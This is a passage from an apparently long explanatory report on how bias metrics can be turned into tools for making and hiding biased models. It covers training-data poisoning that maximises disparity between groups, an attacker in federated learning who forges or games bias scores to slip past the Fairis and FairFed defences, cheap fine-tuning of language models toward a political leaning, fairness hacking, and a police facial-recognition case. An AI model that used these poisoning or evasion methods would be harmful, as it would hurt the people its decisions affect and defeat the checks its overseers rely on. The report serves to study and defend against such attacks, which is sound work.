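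Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, designed an attack that uses a stand-in model to choose which examples to add to the training data to widen the gap between groups while preserving overall performance. On several model types and datasets, the attack reached the maximum possible disparity, where everyone in one group gets the favourable decision and nobody in the other does. Chan and Tong also proved that the attack must succeed against naive Bayes, a simple type of model, if the attacker can add unlimited examples.

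Such an extreme result usually makes the model noticeably less accurate. Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans, and 60% of one and 40% of the other would repay. A lender that approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second is right 60% of the time, and a useful credit model should do better. A milder attack would be harder to detect from accuracy alone. Chan and Tong warn that their attack may go unnoticed if nobody monitors fairness for the targeted group, so the bias metric also helps defend against it.

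In *Fairis*, Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026) use the bias score to defend against deliberately biased models. They consider banks that train a model together without sharing customer records. Each bank trains the model on its own customers' records and sends the model's parameters to a central server, which averages them. A malicious bank could send an accurate but biased model. In an earlier attack they cite, one malicious participant increased the statistical parity gap by up to 90%.

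Under Fairis, each bank also sends its gap in true positive rate, $F_k$, and the server gives it the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is slightly above 1. If three banks have gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and $\eta = 1.01$, their weights are about 45%, 45% and 10%. On credit data from Taiwan, the rule cut the attacker's weight by 41% to 54% compared with a control that ignored the size of each participant's dataset. It gave no protection when the honest participants were already unfair, because the attacker's score no longer stood out.

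The rule also depends on participants reporting their own bias honestly, which someone trying to sabotage a shared model is unlikely to do. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that a forged score would defeat the defence, and that they haven't compared Fairis with FairTrade, the strongest published method against the earlier attack. With one attacker, FairTrade held the disparity to 0.049, compared with 0.442 for FairFed, another method.

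FairFed gives more weight to participants whose bias is close to the average. Trivedi and colleagues prove that an attacker who can work out the average can aim for it and keep nearly full influence. The attacker can thus use the score meant to limit them to find how much bias they can introduce without losing much influence.

*Everyone's a little bit racist* (2026) describes an attack that needs no access to training and instead exploits biases already present in a deployed model.

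### Steering language models with instructions

Anyone who can write instructions for a large language model may be able to change its bias. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked models to avoid stereotypes and to reason about how to do so before answering. This cut their largest model's bias score on BBQ by 84%, even though they never gave the model the formula behind the score. They warn that the technique "can be inverted". Someone using it to make a model more biased wouldn't need a bias metric either, except to check that it had worked.

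The researchers didn't test requests for biased answers, but in one experiment they both raised and lowered a measure of gender bias. The model filled in pronouns for people in 60 occupations, and the researchers compared its use of female pronouns with the share of women in each occupation in US statistics. With no special instruction, the correlation was about 0.6. Asking the largest model to avoid gender bias and to reason first brought the correlation close to 0, while telling the model the real percentage for each occupation brought it close to 1. The researchers take no position on which result is better, since that depends on the use.

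Another experiment tested whether models would recommend that a law professor admit a student to a class, changing only the student's race. Early in its training on human feedback, the largest model was about 15 points less likely to recommend Black students than white ones, even when told to ignore race. The gap closed after about 600 training steps, and by 1,000 steps the model favoured Black students by 10 points, though nobody had asked it to. A developer who measured the gap throughout could have stopped training at almost any value in between.

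### Training on stereotype data

A bias benchmark can also supply examples for training a more biased model. In *WarBias*, Makovska, Zakharchenko and Ostafiichuk (2026) present 1,007 sets of sentences, in Ukrainian and English, about military veterans and people displaced within their own country. Each set has a stereotype, a counter-stereotype and an unrelated sentence about the same group. They acknowledge that data for measuring stereotypes can also be used to train a model towards them.

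They consider this risk low because the stereotypes already appear in public sources and each comes with a counter-stereotype. The first reason is fair as far as knowledge goes, since people can learn elsewhere that some landlords distrust displaced tenants, but the dataset still saves a misuser the work of writing a thousand examples. The second reason is weaker because someone who wants a biased model can reverse which sentence in each pair the model should prefer. Pairing may still protect someone who carelessly trains on the whole dataset. The documentation includes instructions not to use the data to amplify stereotypes or make decisions about individuals, but the licence does not include these restrictions.

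Makovska and colleagues used the pairs to reduce bias in six language models. They trained 48 adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify a model, and measured how often each adapted model preferred the stereotype to the counter-stereotype. This score, for which 50% means balance, fell in 46 of the 48 cases, even though the test used stereotypes that were not in the training data. One of their two methods reduces bias by gradient ascent, which is ordinary training with the sign of each update reversed, so that stereotyped sentences become less probable.

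Most of the Ukrainian adapters overshot, with scores of 20% to 35%. The researchers treat this as an open problem rather than a success. The counter-stereotypes mostly explain outcomes by individual circumstances and don't praise the group, so the result isn't quite the opposite prejudice. But it does show that training can overshoot when it pushes a score down with no target to stop at.

The score also changes more than the model's behaviour does. When the adapted models had to answer ambiguous questions and couldn't say "not enough information", the share of stereotyped answers moved by less than six points in every case. Training towards stereotypes might likewise raise the sentence score a lot but change the model's answers much less.

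### A model tuned to a political leaning

Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests and reported the results in *Danger in the Machine* (2023), an issue brief for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative US think tank. Fourteen tests classified ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning and one as moderate. Rozado then built a right-leaning model, and the announcement quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) states that aim openly. These tests don't compare the treatment of groups, so they aren't bias metrics in the usual sense, but Rozado followed the same sequence of measuring a leaning, choosing a direction, training and measuring again.

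Rozado fine-tuned Davinci, an OpenAI model closely related to ChatGPT, by continuing its training on a small set of examples. The set contained 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers, all curated by hand, plus machine-made rephrasings of the questions. Computing for the trials, training and testing cost less than $300, not counting the work of preparing the answers or the far larger cost of creating Davinci. The new model consistently gave right-of-centre answers on political tests that Rozado had kept out of the training.

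The published comparison is with ChatGPT rather than Davinci before tuning, so it doesn't show how far the tuning moved the model. Later work supports the general point. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left than X might like*, Rozado has since moved models to chosen parts of the political spectrum with little data and computing. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* (2024) describes a team that tuned models to the left and then to the right. They did this partly by showing a model a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to the same question and training it towards one and away from the other.

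Rozado trained the model on examples and did not use the test scores directly. The tests showed which way ChatGPT leaned and were used to check the result, but someone could have written 578 conservative answers without testing ChatGPT first. The case is therefore good evidence that steering a model is cheap, but weaker evidence that steering requires a metric. Rozado presented the model as a warning and recommended that AI systems stay neutral on most questions of value.

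### The comparison with drug discovery

The best-known example of a reversed objective comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company, had a program for designing drug molecules that normally rewards a predicted effect on a disease and penalises predicted toxicity. For a Swiss conference on the misuse of science, the company's researchers changed it to reward both. Ekins reproduces their 2022 account in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. In under six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted to be more toxic. The researchers wrote that before the conference invited them, the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

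Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, describe such methods as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise". Similarly, a training objective with a bias term can reduce or increase a model's bias, depending on the term's sign. In both fields, a score that predicts harm more accurately is also more useful to someone who wants to cause harm.

Getting from a score to actual harm takes more steps with the molecules than with a biased model. As Stańczak and Niazi stress, nobody made or tested the molecules, so the experiment showed how easily the program could be redirected, but not whether its new molecules were toxic. A weapon-maker would still have to produce and deliver one, whereas a biased hiring model can cause harm as soon as an employer uses it. The possible harm from a chemical weapon is far worse, though, and people rejected by a hiring model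 can apply elsewhere unless other employers use the same one.

Secrecy is also less useful for bias metrics than for toxicity predictors. Ekins's team withheld details of their method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. A toxicity predictor depends on a lot of laboratory data, but the statistical parity difference is just one rate minus another, which any competent programmer could work out (a benchmark like WarBias takes much more effort). Anyone who can test the finished hiring model on suitable data can also use the same subtraction to find the gap its developer introduced.

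## How bias scores can mislead or be made to mislead

Job applicants, buyers and regulators often can't test a model themselves, so they depend on the scores the developer reports. A developer can make a biased model look acceptable by testing it on many metrics or groups and reporting only the favorable results, a practice called fairness hacking. This is less risky than building a system that behaves better during audits.

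### Choosing which groups to report

Someone can make a bias score mislead by keeping a single metric and changing the groups it compares. Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people, each with 1,000 randomly assigned yes-or-no attributes, and an algorithm that classified 75% of the people correctly regardless of their attributes. The algorithm was unbiased by design, but the measured gaps between groups were scattered on both sides of zero.

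If an attribute splits the 100 people into equal halves, the standard error of the gap in error rates is nearly nine percentage points. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 of the 1,000 attributes would seem to show discrimination. A critic could report one of those, and the developer could report one of the many attributes with almost no gap. So fairness hacking can make a fair algorithm look biased or a biased one look fair.

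The standard remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are more tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. Meding and Hagendorff tried it on a model that predicts how much medical care people use, based on a large US survey with 134 yes-or-no attributes. The table shows the gaps between Black and white people.

| Metric | Gap | 95% interval, one test | Interval corrected for 134 tests |
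|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −12.1% | −23.8% to −0.3% | −33.4% to 9.3% |
| Error rate | −6.4% | −10.1% to −2.7% | −13.1% to 0.4% |
| Statistical parity | −8.4% | −11.8% to −5.0% | −14.6% to −2.2% |

After the correction, the first two intervals include zero, so those gaps are no longer statistically significant. A dishonest developer could also use the correction to hide a racial gap, by testing race alongside 133 attributes that nobody cares about and correcting for all 134. If they corrected for only three attributes, such as race, sex and age, the interval for the error rate would be about −10.9% to −1.9%, which is still significant. The correction therefore works as a safeguard only if the developer fixes the list of attributes before running the test.

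### Choosing which metric to report

The developer can also keep the groups and look for a metric that gives a good score. Larger samples don't prevent this, because the metrics measure different things. In another simulation, Meding and Hagendorff made the algorithm's accuracy differ by 70 percentage points between two groups, but three of their 12 metrics still showed no significant bias. These included statistical parity and the average odds difference, which averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates.

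Statistical parity can miss large differences in how a model treats qualified people because it ignores who was qualified. The average odds difference takes that into account, but it averages the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, so opposite gaps can cancel out. Suppose a lender has 200 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group would repay. In the first group, its algorithm approves 95 people who would repay and 5 who wouldn't. In the second, it approves 25 who would repay and 75 who wouldn't. Each group gets 100 approvals, so statistical parity shows no gap. The true positive rate is 70 points higher in the first group and the false positive rate is 70 points lower, so the average odds difference is also zero. But a creditworthy person in the second group has a 25% chance of a loan, compared with 95% in the first.

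In the medical data, 4 of the 12 metrics indicated bias against white people and 8 indicated bias against Black people. A developer could support either claim by quoting only one metric.

Meding and Hagendorff recommend that developers publish uncertainty intervals, consider whether a gap is large enough to matter, choose the groups before analysing the data, and justify their choice of metric. They think defences against switching metrics are still at an early stage. Publishing every metric only partly solves the problem, because the results will often conflict and readers need to know why the developer dismissed some of them. In the longer run, they favour checklists and registering the design of a test before running it, which a law could also require. They also want fairness software to calculate confidence intervals by default, and knew of no standard package that did.

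### Why fairness criteria conflict

Some metrics conflict even when everyone is honest and the data are perfect. A risk score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. It has equal error rates if every group has the same share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated high risk, and the same share of reoffenders wrongly rated low risk.

In this invented example, 50 of 100 people in group a reoffend, and 30 of 100 in group b.

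| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 75 | 25 |
| High risk and reoffended | 45 (60%) | 15 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 25 | 75 |
| Low risk and reoffended | 5 (20%) | 15 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 30/50 = 60% | 10/70 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 5/50 = 10% | 15/30 = 50% |

The score is perfectly calibrated, since a high rating means a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups and a low rating means a 20% chance. Yet among people who won't reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely to get a high rating as those in group B.

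Equalising the error rates breaks the calibration. If the false positive and false negative rates were both 30% in each group, 35 of the 50 people rated high risk in group a would reoffend, or 70%, compared with 21 of 42 in group b, or 50%. The same rating would mean a different chance of reoffending in each group.

The general rule follows from counting. If $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends, PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

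$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

When the reoffending rate $p$ differs between groups, PPV, FPR and FNR can't all be equal across groups unless the high rating is never wrong or the model never flags a reoffender. Any useful but imperfect model will then fail at least one of these tests, so a critic can always find a metric that makes it look unfair, and a defender can often find one that makes it look fair.

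### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about algorithmic bias centred on this conflict. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported how the tool had performed in Broward County. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend within two years. The first two rows below are calculated from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
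|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated medium or high, among those who didn't reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, relied on measures like the last row, where the groups are close. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. ProPublica replied that the predictions might serve judges well but look very different to defendants, particularly those wrongly classed as future criminals.

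The formula shows how much of the gap the different reoffending rates could explain. If white defendants had had the same PPV and false negative rate as Black defendants, their false positive rate would have been about 27%. The gap would still have been about 17 points, compared with the 21 that ProPublica measured. So most of the gap is what one would expect from a tool that satisfied Northpointe's criterion. This doesn't settle whether the tool was fair. The data record arrests rather than crimes, so part of the difference in reoffending rates may reflect how the police treat each group.

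An unintentional error in ProPublica's data processing affected the two sides' metrics differently. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the error had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also distorted the predictive values, which depend on the mix of people who do and don't reoffend. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated from only one of those two groups. ProPublica's main finding relied on these error rates, so it still held after the correction.

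Meding and Hagendorff call the dispute arguably the most famous case of fairness hacking, but add that they can't claim either side did it intentionally. The record supports that caution, at least for ProPublica, because it published the predictive values that favoured Northpointe alongside its own findings, and someone hacking the result would have left those values out.

### Different tests rank the same models differently

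Honest bias reports may still lead a buyer to choose the wrong model, because different methods can rank the same models differently. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five language models using three common methods: accuracy on BBQ's questions about stereotypes, another model's rating of how biased the answers were, and the change in tone when a prompt mentioned a different group. For nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second on the ratings and third on tone. For gender bias, Flan-T5-XL was best on the ratings and worst on tone.

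BBQ accuracy rewards fairness, but also confident reading, which has little to do with prejudice. One BBQ question describes a British guest who was rude at a party, then asks who is a rude guest. Llama answered "Not answerable", which BBQ counts as wrong, although one rude evening doesn't prove much about a person. Another weakness is that the ratings came from Llama 3.1 70B, one of the five models tested. With only five models and no statistical measure of agreement, this study shows that rankings can differ, but not how often.

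*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compared ten tests on ten more capable models. Eight tests found gender bias connected with occupations. The other two, including BBQ, found almost none, because these models usually answered "unknown" or "equal". On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the eight tests' agreement on how the models ranked was 0.07, no better than chance. The comparison would have detected strong agreement but was too small to rule out weak agreement, and the researchers had rebuilt the tests themselves.

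One possible explanation is that the models were too similar to rank. To check this, the researchers added six weaker models. Several tests then became more consistent with themselves, but they still didn't agree with each other. This suggests the tests measure different things, though the check didn't include the two most reliable ones.

The tests even gave conflicting results about which group the models favoured. Models tended to follow male stereotypes about jobs when they wrote freely about people, but they tended to pick the woman when choosing between two equally good candidates. In a similar test of social class, they chose the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions.

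Mistral Large, for example, had the most stereotyped results when it described people and when it worked out whom a pronoun referred to. In the hiring test, it favoured neither sex. GPT-5.2 had the least stereotyped descriptions, but its hiring score implies that it chose the woman about four times in five. An employer who wanted to avoid women might pick Mistral Large on the strength of its descriptions and get a model that chose evenly. An employer who wanted equal treatment might pick GPT-5.2 and get a model that favoured women. (The hiring test had only 12 items, so the scores for individual models are rough.)

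Changing the wording or format of a single test can also change its results. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) asked eight models about 200 stereotyped statements, wording the same question five ways. In 17.1% of cases, the model's answer changed between wordings. Some of this was randomness. Across three requests, answers changed in 10.5% of cases when the wording varied and in 6.3% when it stayed the same. Rewording mostly preserved the models' ranking, but changing the task format reversed the order of 9 of the 28 pairs of models.

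Variation like this also gives a dishonest developer more scores to choose from. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, used seven language models to write questions that might provoke four chatbots into offensive answers about women. Llama 3 8B appeared to be the worst of the four across all the questions, but the best on those written by Mistral 7B. A developer could choose Mistral 7B's questions by chance or to make Llama 3 8B look good, and a reader who saw only the final score couldn't tell which.

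### Bias scores may not predict who gets the job

Many bias metrics compare the scores a model gives to candidates before anyone decides whom to hire. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* tested whether such metrics predict unequal outcomes. The researchers had ten language models screen CVs for four jobs and grade essays by native and non-native English speakers. They then simulated many rounds of selection, in which only the highest-scoring candidates succeeded, and compared each metric with the resulting gaps in selection rates.

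| Metric | Correlation with selection gap, CVs | Correlation with selection gap, essays |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average score | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

The second and third metrics measure how far apart the groups' whole score distributions are. Like the difference in averages, they worked fairly well for essays but badly for CVs, where they often ranked more biased models as fairer. This may be because the CV scores were much more lopsided and had more extreme values.

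Two groups can have the same average score but different chances of being hired. Suppose three candidates from group A score 80, 80 and 50, and three from group B all score 70. Both groups average 70, so a bias score based on the difference in averages is zero. But an employer who hires the two highest scorers will hire both from group A.

The rank-biserial correlation compares every candidate in one group with every candidate in the other. It is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher, minus the share in which the second group's does. In the example, group a's candidate scores higher in six of the nine pairs and lower in three, so the correlation is 6/9 − 3/9 = 0.33, which correctly indicates an advantage for group a. This metric did best, perhaps because it uses the order of the candidates, as the selection does. That is also a good reason to use it for this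 kind of decision.

A metric can be even further removed from the hiring decision when the model only summarises CVs for a manager. Zollo and colleagues had five small models summarise 250 invented CVs, giving each CV white, Black, Asian and Hispanic names in turn. They scored the summaries by their overlap with a reference summary, a common measure of quality. Every model's scores were almost equal across the groups, and Llama 2 7B had the highest average. But when another language model acted as the hiring manager and read Llama 2's summaries, it invited white candidates to interview at a 5% higher rate than Black or Hispanic candidates. With Gemma 2's summaries, the largest gap was under 2%. An employer using the quality score could have chosen Llama 2 and truthfully said that it had passed a fairness test.

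A bias score can also hide bias when opposite errors cancel out. *Keeping Up with the Language Models* describes a test of whether models draw unjustified conclusions about groups. On questions about religion, a model called ELECTRA scores 37.83 for errors that follow stereotypes and 37.83 for errors that go against them. Its combined bias score is therefore 0.00, the same as for a model that makes no mistakes. The paper recommends reporting the two kinds of error separately. It also recommends separating cases where a model makes the same mistake about both groups, which probably reflect poor reading rather than bias.

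### A lower score without less bias

Developers often use the same metric to reduce bias and to check that they have reduced it. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) examined eight attempts to remove bias from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that many language systems use to represent words. Each attempt improved the score it was designed to improve. By Bommasani and Liang's own measure, only one reduced bias. The paper reports that the other seven increased it, although one increase is too small to show at three decimal places.

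Six of the eight attempts targeted a metric with a basic flaw. To measure gender bias in the word "scientist", it added the word's similarity to "man" to its similarity to "woman", when it should have compared them. Suppose the similarities are 0.5 for "man" and 0.3 for "woman", and a developer lowers them to 0.4 and 0.1. The sum falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so the bias score improves. But the difference grows from 0.2 to 0.3, so "scientist" is now more strongly associated with men relative to women.

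The researchers also tested their measure against outside evidence, which matters because it would be reasonable to doubt a comparison that used their own measure as the standard. Over the twentieth century, their measure of gender bias in texts had a correlation of 0.83 with the gender imbalance in US occupations, compared with −0.65 for the flawed metric.

Damage to a model can also look like an improvement. For example, *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* tested switching off attention heads in two language models, using questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counted as unfair if the model chose a group and as fair if it declined to choose.

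In one test, switching off a set of heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered the share of unfair answers from 70.8% to 58.2%. The lower figure excludes 25 of the 80 answers, which no longer fitted either category; 32 of the other 55 were unfair. An evaluator who counted the 25 unusable answers as fair would have reported a rate of 40%. The author excluded this test because the model was too badly damaged, and switching off heads never reduced unfairness in the remaining tests.

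The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. Qwen 2.5 7B gave unfair answers 97% of the time when the prompt assigned it a role designed to provoke them, and 18% of the time without it. Anyone comparing two models therefore needs to know that both had the same instructions and could still write properly.

### How a weak metric affects each employer

A weak metric, like a noisy one, makes it harder to choose either a biased model or a fair one. In the earlier example, 20 equally accurate hiring models have real gaps that average 12 points, with a standard deviation of 3. If the CV correlations above applied to these models, each employer could expect roughly the following results.

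| Metric used to choose | Real gap, choosing the lowest score | Real gap, choosing the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect metric | 6.4 points | 17.6 points |
| Correlation of 0.86 | 7.2 points | 16.8 points |
| Correlation of 0.13 | 11.3 points | 12.7 points |

With the weakest metric, both employers end up close to where they would have been without it. Testing more people would reduce random error, but it wouldn't make the metric measure the right thing. The careful employer may also be falsely reassured, as with noisy scores.

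The hostile employer may also be able to avoid the problem by running each model on a few thousand old applications, if it has them, and counting how many applicants the model selects from each group. This gives the statistical parity difference for the job in question, so the employer doesn't have to rely on a public benchmark to predict it. A careful employer can run the same test, but a buyer who sees only published scores can't. Weak benchmarks therefore probably mislead outside buyers more than they obstruct an employer who wants to discriminate.

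Supporters of measurement reply that these are arguments for better tests. Zollo and colleagues compared the CV summaries by tone, length, and words suggesting emotional intelligence or reliability, qualities an employer might want in a social worker. Gemma 2 treated the groups more equally than Llama 2 on all of these measures, as it did in the simulated interviews. The study covered only five models and used an artificial manager, but measures chosen for the task would have identified the fairer model when the general quality score didn't.

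Using a wider range of questions also helps, even with the same number of responses. Gan and colleagues compared ways of allocating 200 responses per model. With a single form of question, the score was off by an average of 10.63 points. When they drew the responses at random from many forms, the average error fell to 1.86 points, and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 20.6% to 4.8%. They measured these errors against the average over all their question forms, so the figures show how closely a small test matches a large one, not whether the large one predicts discrimination at work.

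A developer who runs several tests also has more results to choose from, so the benefit depends on reporting all of them, with confidence intervals. The intervals matter because many current tests are too short to distinguish between similar models. Guey and colleagues estimate that ranking such models reliably would require about 248 items instead of 40 in the test based on descriptions of people, and about 1,000 instead of 32 in one based on agreement with paired statements. The hiring test, the closest of the three to a real decision, would need only about 38 instead of 12.

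## Organisations that measured a bias and kept the biased system

An organisation may learn from a reliable test that its system is biased and still decide to keep using it. British police did this in 2024 with the software they use to identify suspects from photographs. An independent laboratory had found that the software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. Police chiefs ordered a stricter setting that reduced the bias, then dropped it a month later because it produced fewer leads.

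### How the search works

UK police forces share a Police National Database, which includes about 19 million photographs of people in custody. An officer with a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a doorbell camera, can search the database for the same face. Software from the German company Cognitec scores each custody photograph for similarity to the picture and lists the highest-scoring ones above a threshold. Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test.

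If the suspect isn't in the database, every match is wrong and makes someone else a possible suspect. The people at risk are therefore those whose photographs the police hold, some of whom were never charged with anything.

A lower threshold identifies more people, both correctly and incorrectly. Choosing a threshold is much like choosing between models, because each threshold has its own error rates and gaps between groups.

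### What the laboratory measured

The Home Office, the department responsible for policing, commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, which specialises in measurement. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister Sarah Jones (2025) said the test was meant to help forces check that they were meeting their legal duty to consider equality.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test in which researchers photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. The volunteers were police cadets or came from agencies for actors and extras. The database contained another picture of the volunteer in 3,513 searches but not in 3,914 others, where any match was therefore false.

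The table's second column gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database. The other columns give the share that returned a false match when the person wasn't.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, all | White | Asian | Black | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
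| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, searches for Black women returned a false match almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. That ratio is very imprecise because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if there had been only one false match. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between white people and the other two groups (p < 0.001).

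At the looser setting of 0.70, the ratio between the false match rates for Black and white women drops to about five, but the gap grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. Someone who quoted only the ratio could therefore present this setting as fairer, although it produces far more false matches for both groups.

At 0.90, the strictest setting, the software made no false matches but was still biased, finding 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the white volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers. The 0.85 setting looks like the best compromise. The differences in false matches between groups were too small to be statistically significant, and the rate of correct matches was only 1.6 percentage points lower than at 0.80.

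The laboratory adds that the mix of people the police search for can affect who gets falsely matched more than the software's bias does. To show this, it reweighted the searches to match arrest figures. White men then made up about 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. For Asian men the figures were about 7% and 27%. Black women were only 1% of the people searched for, so their share of the false matches was fairly small (9%), though still nine times their share of the searches.

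### The stricter threshold and its reversal

The laboratory gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, according to another parliamentary answer, *Police* (Jones, 2026). In December 2025, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, 2025) revealed what the police did next, drawing on internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces.

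Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a once effective tactic now gave them little, and the council reversed its order the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias", but described a significant reduction in "operational effectiveness".

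The police therefore knew about the bias and had already tried a less biased setting when they returned to the earlier one. It is less clear what ministers knew. Jones says they first heard of the bias in October 2024, but that doesn't show whether anyone asked them about the reversal.

An earlier warning came from Home Office tests in 2022. Wilding and Boffey report that these tests, run after a software update, found seven times as many correct matches as before. The tests also found more false matches for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups.

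The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only in the week or so before the laboratory's report came out. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), given that the regulator had dealt regularly with the Home Office and the police.

The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The government's summary gives the rate of finding the right person at the operational setting as "over 99%". If that figure comes from the laboratory's table, the threshold was probably 0.80 or lower, where the large gaps are. The summary describes the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

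### What the lost leads were worth

The forces justify the reversal by saying that the stricter setting cut the share of searches producing a lead from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost leads would have identified people who had committed serious crimes, and a missed match also harms victims. But a search counts as producing a lead whether or not the match is correct, so the drop doesn't show how many suspects the police missed.

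The stricter setting returned matches in only 14 of every 100 searches. If it still found 92% of the people who were in the database, as the 0.90 threshold did in the laboratory, then at most about 15 searches in 100 were for someone in the database. The old setting returned matches in 56 of every 100 searches, so at least 41 of those would have contained only false matches. Most of the leads the forces lost by using the stricter setting would then have been false.

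The laboratory tested sharp, mostly well-posed pictures of volunteers, but real searches may use street-camera footage that is blurred or taken from above, which lowers the score of a correct match. A threshold that discarded few correct matches in the laboratory could therefore discard many in practice. The laboratory warns that police may need to adjust the threshold for image quality. However, the real database is about 100 times the size of the test one, so each search has many more chances to produce a false match.

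The police could have settled this by following up a sample of old searches and counting how many of the lost matches were correct, but Wilding and Boffey report no such count. Without it, "operational effectiveness" partly measures how many innocent people the system lists. Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases", and the answer depends on the same count.

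### People check every match

The government's main defence is that the software doesn't decide anything. A trained operator reviews each potential match, followed by an investigating officer. They must treat it as intelligence rather than evidence and find other support before acting. These rules predate the test, and the police reissued the guidance after it. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned because of a false match.

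Checks like these can prevent a lot of harm without making the system more equal. If officers reject nine out of ten false matches in every group, the rates at 0.80 fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women, but the ratio between them doesn't change. The checks are also hard to do well, because the software picks out the people in a huge database who look most like the suspect.

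In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at home in Southampton for a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that facial recognition software had matched Choudhury with the suspect, who Choudhury says looked about ten years younger. Police held him for nearly ten hours. His photograph was in the database only because he had been wrongly arrested in 2021, when he was the victim of an attack.

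Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias" in the technology. The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying that officers had made their own visual comparison. One false match can't prove bias, since white people are falsely matched too, but the case shows that an officer's comparison can fail to catch an error. The arrest happened after the government had published the laboratory's figures. An officer told Choudhury that there was no need to raise the case as a wider lesson for the organisation, because a strategic review was already under way.

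The police inspectorate looked at the checks later in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage of the inspection, reports that some investigators didn't know a match was only intelligence, some made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the software. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. These findings weaken the government's defence, which depends on officers knowing and following the rules.

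### The slow replacement

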